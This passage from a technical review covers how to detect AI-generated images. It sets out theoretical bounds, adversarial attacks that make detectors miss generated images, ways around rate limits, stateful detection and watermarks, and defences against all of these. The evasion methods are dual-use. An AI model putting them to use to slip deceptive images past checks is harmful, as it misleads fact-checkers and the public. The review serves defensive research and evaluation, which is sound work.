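Detection also has a theoretical limit, which depends on how much generated images differ from real ones. The total variation distance, TV, measures this difference. It is the largest gap between the probabilities that a generated image and a real image fall in the same set, over all possible sets of images. A TV of 0 means that the two distributions are identical, and 1 means that they don't overlap. For any detector,

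$$\text{FNR} \ge 1-\text{FPR}-\text{TV} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{AUROC} \le \frac{1}{2}+\text{TV}-\frac{\text{TV}^2}{2}$$

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) applies the second bound to text and shows that some pairs of distributions reach it exactly. *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (Bai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) discusses both bounds for images. If TV fell to 0.1, every detector with a 5% false positive rate would miss at least 85% of generated images, and no detector's AUROC could exceed 0.595.

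The bound also means that an AUROC of 0.99 is possible only if TV is at least 0.86. The retrained Wang detector reached 0.99 in RAID, so those generated images still differed greatly from the photographs. The bound therefore can't explain why the detector then failed under attack.

Carlini and Farid altered only the generated images, and flipping their lowest bits reduced the detector's AUROC to 0.0005. Reversing the detector's scores would separate the altered images from photographs almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9995, so the attack fooled this detector without making the images statistically similar to photographs. Reversing the scores wouldn't work as a defence, because unaltered generated images would then pass.

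Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors*, connect the limit to robustness. They require a detector to keep its label when someone adds random noise to its internal representation of an image. Let $\sigma$ be the size of that noise and $W$ the average distance that the representations of one class would have to move to match the other's. If the noise is Gaussian and never changes the label, their bound becomes

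$$\text{AUROC} \le \frac{1}{2}+\psi-\frac{\psi^2}{2}, \qquad \psi=\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{W}{2\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

The error function, erf, rises from 0 towards 1 as the classes move apart. If the noise is as large as the distance between the classes, the AUROC can't exceed 0.81. If the distance is four times the noise, the bound is 0.999 and hardly matters. As generated images become more like real ones, the distance between the classes, $W$, shrinks, and a detector loses either accuracy or tolerance to noise.

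Saberi and colleagues tested this on manipulated faces from FaceForensics++, training detectors with different amounts of noise. The detectors that tolerated more noise had lower AUROCs, as the theory predicts. But $W$ depends on the features a detector uses, so a better representation could move the classes further apart. The bound also concerns random noise, and a detector that tolerates a lot of it can still fail against a deliberately chosen change.

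One of the two main replies to the pessimistic reading comes from *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023), which shows that many samples from one source can reveal a difference too small to detect in a single sample. If the total variation distance is $\delta$ for one sample, it is at least $1-2e^{-n\delta^2/2}$ for $n$ independent samples. With $\delta$ at 0.1 and 500 samples, the best possible AUROC is at least 0.986. The proof is about text, but the same mathematics would apply to an account that posts hundreds of independently generated pictures. It wouldn't help a newsroom that has only one picture to check.

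Bai and colleagues instead argue that generated images will remain distinguishable because generative models, unlike cameras, favour likely pixels. Their detector hides part of an image and has a generative model fill it in, on the theory that a model restores its own images more accurately than photographs. They assume that generated content has a higher average log-likelihood than real content, and conclude that it is "always possible" to tell the two apart. But this gap guarantees only that the total variation distance (TV) is above zero, which may still be too small for reliable detection, and the assumption could fail for future generators.

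### What a high false negative rate implies

If a detector catches an image but misses it after a barely visible change, its label must depend on something other than the visible scene. A single experiment is enough to support this inference, whether the attacker used gradients, scores or labels. We can also reasonably infer that, at the threshold tested, the detector is unreliable against anyone who can make that change.

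A high false negative rate is weak evidence of fragility unless the rate before the attack is also known. The Wang detector missed 97% of unaltered images from one diffusion model, and training it on such images might fix that without making it any harder to attack.

A detector can have a high false negative rate even when generated images are still distinguishable from photographs. Its threshold may be badly placed, or another detector may catch the same images easily, as happened with the faces that Square Attack had tuned to a single target. Even if every existing detector performed at chance, a better one might still find a difference. Failed detectors therefore put no upper bound on the total variation distance (TV) between real and generated images, although a single successful detector puts a lower bound on it.

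## Which defences reduce false negatives, and at what cost?

An obvious way to defend a detector is to train it on attacked images. Adversarial training does this by running an attack at every training step. For each image $x_i$ with true label $y_i$, the attack looks for the change $\delta_i$ within a cap $\epsilon$ that makes the detector most wrong. Training then adjusts the detector's weights $\theta$ to get the altered image right:

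$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The method is a standard defence for object classifiers. Diao and colleagues tried it on the Wang detector and UnivFD, using two versions. The basic version trains on altered images. The other, TRADES, also trains on the originals and penalises the detector when its output for an altered image differs from its output for the original. The table shows accuracy, in per cent, before and under a PGD attack:

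| Detector and training images | Basic, no attack | Basic, attacked | TRADES, no attack | TRADES, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, ProGAN | 50.6 | 49.9 | 50.1 | 6.5 |
| Wang, Stable Diffusion | 50.7 | 49.7 | 55.2 | 9.4 |
| UnivFD, ProGAN | 69.6 | 0 | 95.5 | 0 |
| UnivFD, Stable Diffusion | 49.7 | 0.7 | 56.8 | 0 |

The Wang detector scored about 50% with and without an attack, but this does not show that it is robust, because a detector that gave every image the same label would score the same. No attack could change that detector's labels, but it would be useless. UnivFD kept an accuracy of 95.5% in one case, but the attack made it miss every generated image and flag every photograph.

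Diao and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can't be applied directly to these detectors. They argue that a detector learns the generator's faint traces early in training, and the attack then removes those traces, leaving the detector nothing stable to learn from. They also blame an imbalance in the data, but this is less convincing because both training sets contain equal numbers of photographs and generated images.

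UnivFD's zeros may have a simpler cause. Training usually changes only the detector's final linear layer. If Diao and colleagues kept that design, adversarial training could not have made the underlying CLIP features more stable. Two standard recipes failed on two detectors, but their results do not show whether smaller changes during training, or a different starting network, would work.

A milder option is to blur and compress more of the training images. When Diao and colleagues raised the share from 10% to 50% for a Swin detector, PGD's success rate fell from 99.3% to 87.3%, but their own attack still succeeded on 99.2% of images.

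### When a failed attack proves little

A detector can also appear robust because of gradient masking, the near-zero gradients that probably weakened some of Diao and colleagues' transfer attacks.

An attack may fail because the detector is extremely confident. For a generated image, the gradient of the usual training loss is proportional to $f(x)-1$, where $f(x)$ is the detector's score. If the score is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1, the gradient is 0 and the attack doesn't change the image, even though the decision boundary may be very close.

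Diao and colleagues noticed the problem when adding momentum to a basic gradient attack, which normally strengthens it, made almost no difference. PGD differs from the basic attack only in that it starts from a randomly shifted copy of the image. These are the success rates, in per cent, for an attacker with full access, counting photographs and generated images together:

| Detector and training images | Basic attack | With momentum | PGD |
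|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, ProGAN | 52.1 | 52.1 | 78.3 |
| Wang, Stable Diffusion | 78.3 | 78.3 | 99.3 |
| MobileNet, ProGAN | 75.4 | 75.4 | 97.6 |
| MobileNet, Stable Diffusion | 58.9 | 59.0 | 97.1 |

The last detector withstands 41% of attempts with the basic attack, but only 3% when the attack uses a random start. Testing it with the basic attack alone would therefore overstate its robustness.

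Gradient masking is even less useful against black-box attackers, because a label-only search never uses the target's gradient and a transfer attack uses the surrogate's. A developer who reports robustness should therefore include attacks that don't depend on the detector's own gradient. If one of those succeeds more often than an attack with full access, the full-access attack probably wasn't working properly.

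### Robust features

Mavali and colleagues replaced the ordinary CLIP network in UnivFD with RobustCLIP, then trained the final linear layer as usual. RobustCLIP is a version of CLIP adversarially trained to give an altered image nearly the same features as the original. That training used no "real" or "generated" labels, so it didn't depend on the faint traces that seem to have caused trouble for Diao and colleagues.

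They tested two variants. R2 uses a network trained against changes of up to 2 steps out of 255 per colour value, and R4 uses one trained against changes of up to 4. The attacks could change each value by up to 8 steps. At a 5% false positive rate, the results convert to these false negative rates:

| Attack | UnivFD | R2 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1% | 37.6% | 45.6% |
| Three surrogates | 100% | 63.3% | 62.1% |
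| Three surrogates, varied input | 100% | 83.1% | 70.3% |
| One pattern for all images | 99.2% | 63.9% | 63.6% |
| Up to 500 queries | 78.7% | 61.6% | 62.5% |

The results look better when measured by AUROC. Under the varied-input attack, the strongest of these, AUROC rises from 0.1 for UnivFD to 60.5 for R2 and 72.2 for R4, although the paper's text gives 68.9 and 75.7. Yet about 70% of the attacked images still get past the better variant. On unaltered images, AUROC falls from 91.4 to 88.3 for R2 and 84.4 for R4.

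Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. Out of every 100 generated images, R4 misses 11.5 more than UnivFD when none are altered and 29.7 fewer when all carry the varied-input attack. It therefore reduces total misses only if more than about 28% of generated images carry that attack. For R2, the break-even point is about 17%. An operator might still choose R4 at a lower attack rate if the attacked images are the most harmful.

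These calculations use the rates without adjustment, but in the attack tests Mavali and colleagues also altered the photographs used to set the threshold. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, R4's accuracy under the varied-input attack was 65.9%, compared with 3.1% for UnivFD. Half the images were generated, so R4's false negative rate at that threshold could be as high as 68%.

The defence also helped on compressed images. After the medium processing that imitates a social media upload, UnivFD missed every image altered by the varied-input attack, while R2 missed 61% and R4 missed 64%. R2 is the better choice here because it also misses slightly fewer compressed images when there is no attack.

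Mavali and colleagues used the same attacks as in their earlier experiments and report no attacks adapted to the defence. Their surrogates were ordinary detectors that were not built on RobustCLIP. An attacker who suspected this defence could build a surrogate on RobustCLIP, which is public. UnivFD had seemed robust until researchers attacked it with a surrogate that also used CLIP. A better-informed attacker would therefore probably get more than 70% of images past R4. Mavali and colleagues present the defence as a preliminary demonstration.

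### Limits on queries and output

A service can make a label-only search harder by limiting how many images each user may submit. HIVE's rate limit, for example, kept Mavali and colleagues to 200 images. But some searches need very few queries, and the median was 12 in most tests of the label-only attack on face forgery detectors. A limit low enough to stop those searches would also stop many ordinary users, and an attacker could get around it by opening several accounts.

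The service can also return less precise scores. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, describe cutting off digits or adding noise as an easy defence against attacks that use scores. Noise makes such attacks more expensive, but an attacker can average it out. Suppose that each returned score has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, and that a trial change lowers the true score by 0.01. If the attacker averages $k$ replies for the image before the change and $k$ after it, the standard deviation of the measured difference is

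$$0.05\sqrt{\frac{2}{k}}$$

To bring this down to half the true difference, the attacker needs $k=200$, which means 400 queries instead of two for each comparison. A service could give the same reply whenever it receives the same file, but the attacker could then submit slightly different copies.

If the noise affects only the displayed score, a label-only search is just as easy as before. If it also affects the label, honest users get worse answers. For example, with the same noise and a threshold of 0.5, an image with a true score of 0.45 would score above the threshold about 16% of the time.

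### Remembering earlier submissions

An attacker who repeatedly queries a detector to find a way past it has to submit many versions of the same picture. Stateful detection looks for this pattern by comparing each new submission with earlier ones. Blacklight, a well-known stateful system, rounds colour values coarsely, cuts the image into short runs of values, and computes a hash (a compact fingerprint) for each run. Small changes to an image leave many fingerprints intact, so a submission that shares many of them with an earlier one is suspicious. Blacklight compares submissions from all users, so opening more accounts doesn't help the attacker.

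Honest users also submit similar images, which weakens this approach, so Lee and colleagues add a second stage. Once the system has found at least 15 similar queries, a statistical test checks whether their scores are correlated over time. In an attack, each query depends on earlier replies, so the scores tend to drift in a pattern that harmless similar images shouldn't show. The operator can run this test on scores that users never see.

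Lee and colleagues tested the systems on object classifiers. For ImageNet, they made 100 sequences of each of four kinds, with 50 queries per sequence. The table shows how many sequences each system flagged:

| Sequence | Blacklight, default | Blacklight, tuned | Two-stage system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack queries | 100 | 41 | 100 |
| Unrelated photographs | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy copies of one image | 76 | 0 | 0 |
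| Stills from a camera feed | 96 | 0 | 0 |

Blacklight either caught every attack but raised false alarms on most sequences of similar images, or raised no false alarms but missed 59% of attacks. The two-stage system made no mistakes in this test, and it needs only roughly 25 megabytes of memory and about five milliseconds per query on ImageNet.

False alarms could matter a lot for a public AI-image detector. When a suspicious picture goes viral, many people may submit slightly different crops and screenshots of it. These would resemble the camera stills, so Blacklight's default settings would probably flag them. The second stage might clear them, since strangers' uploads don't depend on one another's results, but the study did not test this.

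Slow detection is a more serious problem. On ImageNet, the two-stage system took an average of 45 queries to identify an attack. It can't flag one before the fifteenth similar query, so a search that succeeds after 12 queries finishes undetected. Defenders of object classifiers have more time, because HopSkipJump needed 20,000 to 24,000 queries against an undefended classifier in this study.

Attackers can also disguise their queries. Lee and colleagues evaded Blacklight by shifting one randomly chosen value in every run, which changes nearly all the fingerprints but little of the picture. They also tested OARS, an attack that first probes the defence to learn how much random variation it needs to avoid a match. Against Blacklight on 20 ImageNet pictures, two OARS attacks succeeded 35% and 55% of the time, although successful attacks averaged about 23,000 and 41,000 queries. Neither succeeded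 against the first stage of the new system within 50,000 queries, but with only 20 pictures, the true success rate could still be as high as 17%.

Rate limits, noisy scores and stateful detection all depend on the attacker querying the target repeatedly. An attacker who prepares an image entirely on surrogate models submits it only once, so there are no repeated queries to limit, no series of scores to disturb and no earlier versions in the database to match. The varied-input attack, which cut the average AUROC of four detectors to 2 or less, works this way.

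### A detector that compares textures

Stopping transfer attacks requires changing the detector. *Ghosts Beneath Textures* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a detector that uses the relations between textures in different parts of an image. The researchers argue that each generator leaves its own texture pattern, so a detector that memorises particular patterns will fail on new generators. The relations between local and overall texture should be more stable.

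Their detector, DTS-Det, first removes the coarse content of an image and keeps a filtered version of the fine detail. A small network turns this into one number for each patch of the image. The numbers then influence a vision transformer called DINOv3. In a transformer, each patch gathers information from the others through a step called attention, and DTS-Det adds the texture numbers $m$ to the attention weights:

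$$\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}+\lambda m\right)V$$

$Q$ and $K$ determine how relevant the patches are to one another, $V$ holds the information they pass on, and $d$ is a scaling constant. Patches with a stronger texture signal count for more, and $\lambda$, which is learned in training, controls how much more. A second network, SigLIP2, analyses the picture's content, and a final layer combines the two results.

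The researchers tested DTS-Det on RAID's attacked images, which were prepared against other detectors. Its accuracy was 94.1% on unaltered images and 88.1%, 78.4% and 81.6% on attacked images with caps of 8, 16 and 32 steps. UnivFD, trained on the same data, fell from 76.9% to 69.8% at 8 steps and 52.1% at 16.

These accuracies combine photographs and generated images. If half the test images were generated, as the paper states, DTS-Det's false negative rate could be at most 24%, 43% and 37% at the three caps. These limits are tentative. On unaltered RAID images, the paper reports an accuracy of 94.1% and an F1 score (a combination of precision and the share of generated images caught) of 91.9, but with that accuracy on an evenly split set, F1 would be at least 93.7. The set may have been uneven, or the figures may be averages over smaller groups.

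Oddly, the detector also did better at 32 steps than at 16, and with 2,000 images the gap is probably too large to be chance. Changes of 32 steps may disturb the texture in a way the detector recognises. If the photographs in the test were unaltered, the detector would then be able to identify the generated images by the noise itself.

DTS-Det also did well against reconstruction, in which the attacker passes a generated image through a diffusion model again to overwrite traces of generation. Its accuracy was 95.2% on reconstructed images, compared with 99.6% on the full set of unaltered test images. AIDE, the most accurate of the earlier published detectors before reconstruction, fell from 87.3% to 49.9%. Ordinary JPEG compression at quality 40 harmed DTS-Det more than reconstruction did, lowering its accuracy to 90.9%.

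The paper excludes white-box attacks and attacks optimised against DTS-Det, and its attacker can't query the detector. DTS-Det could therefore do well against RAID partly because it has little in common with RAID's surrogates. DINOv3 and SigLIP2 are both published networks, so an attacker could build a closer surrogate, and an attack using one is the most important missing test.

### Flagging altered images

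Another approach leaves the detector unchanged and adds a separate check for adversarial changes. *VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) adds such a check to a CLIP model that classifies objects. Three small networks each use CLIP's internal features to score how likely the image is to have been adversarially altered. VoteAlign averages the scores and compares the result with a threshold set on normal images. To reduce false alarms, it flags an image only if a fourth classifier also detects an attack.

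Wan and Yang trained VoteAlign on 8,000 pairs of normal and attacked images. On new images altered with PGD, it detected 99.97% of the attacks that had fooled the classifier, with 27 false alarms among 100,000 normal images. The best earlier method detected 95.56%, with 89 false alarms. VoteAlign's lowest detection rate across five kinds of attack was 99.48%. It adds about 2.6 milliseconds per image.

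With so few false alarms, the check would be practical even where attacks are rare. If a platform received 100,000 pictures and 100 of them had been attacked, the check would, at these rates, flag about 100 pictures correctly and 27 wrongly. Someone would still have to decide whether a flagged picture is AI-generated, because people can also add adversarial changes to genuine photographs to discredit them.

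These rates may not apply to AI-image detectors, because Wan and Yang tested changes of at most 3 steps designed to fool an object classifier. An AI-image detector relies on different evidence, and its attackers may use different frequencies or start from a real photograph.

The attacks also targeted only the classifier, and VoteAlign examined the finished images afterwards. An attacker who knows about the check can try to fool both at once. Wan and Yang distinguish attacks on a classifier from adaptive attacks that take the added check into account. In a black-box setting, the attacker may not need to know that there are two systems. If the service rejects any image that either system flags, it still returns a single label, and an attacker who sees only that label can search for an image that passes both. That search might be much harder, but the published detection rates don't measure how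 much.

### Watermarks and signed metadata

Watermarks and signed metadata provide evidence of an image's origin without relying on a detector to find traces of generation in the pixels. A watermark is a hidden signal that the generator adds to the image itself. Signed metadata is a record attached to the file, with a cryptographic signature that reveals tampering.

Google's watermark, SynthID, has helped expose several fakes. Сизов's *Система детектора дипфейків Google використана для розвінчання містифікації Макконнелла* (2026) describes a picture from July 2026 that appeared to show US senator Mitch McConnell in distress in a hospital bed. The fact-checking site Snopes found a SynthID watermark in it, which had survived repeated screenshots. In September, Full Fact used a SynthID watermark to show that a supposed photograph of Britain's home secretary came from OpenAI's tools (*AI image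 of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online*, 2026). Google has since launched a free checking tool, which Ubergizmo covered in October (*Is It Real Or AI?*, 2026).

A watermark can identify an image only if its generator added one. Google's Gemini models do, and OpenAI joined the scheme in May 2026. If a share $p$ of generated images carry a watermark and the checker finds a share $q$ of those, the check alone has a false negative rate of $1-pq$. If $p$ were 60% and $q$ were 95%, the rate would be 43%. If a platform also ran a detector that misses 40% of generated images, and the two made their mistakes independently, together they would miss about 17%. If an attack made the detector miss every generated image, the combined rate would return to 43%.

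That figure applies only if attackers use the same generators as everyone else. As Mavali and colleagues point out, attackers can use their own models, or remove the watermark or metadata before posting the image. For an image from a generator that adds no watermark, $p$ is zero and the extra check does not help. The absence of a watermark is therefore very weak evidence that an image is real.

Attackers also get a result each time they submit an image to a public checking tool. They could alter a watermarked picture until the tool stops detecting the watermark, much as they would search for an image that passes a detector. The operator would again have to choose between rate limits and convenience.

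Watermark checks can also produce false positives. Full Fact (2026) reported on 21 October that Google's tool had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they weren't. Google updated the tool after the investigation. These cases show that a positive result needs checking, but they don't give an error rate. The label is also broad enough to cover a genuine photograph retouched with an AI tool, even if the event happened exactly as shown.
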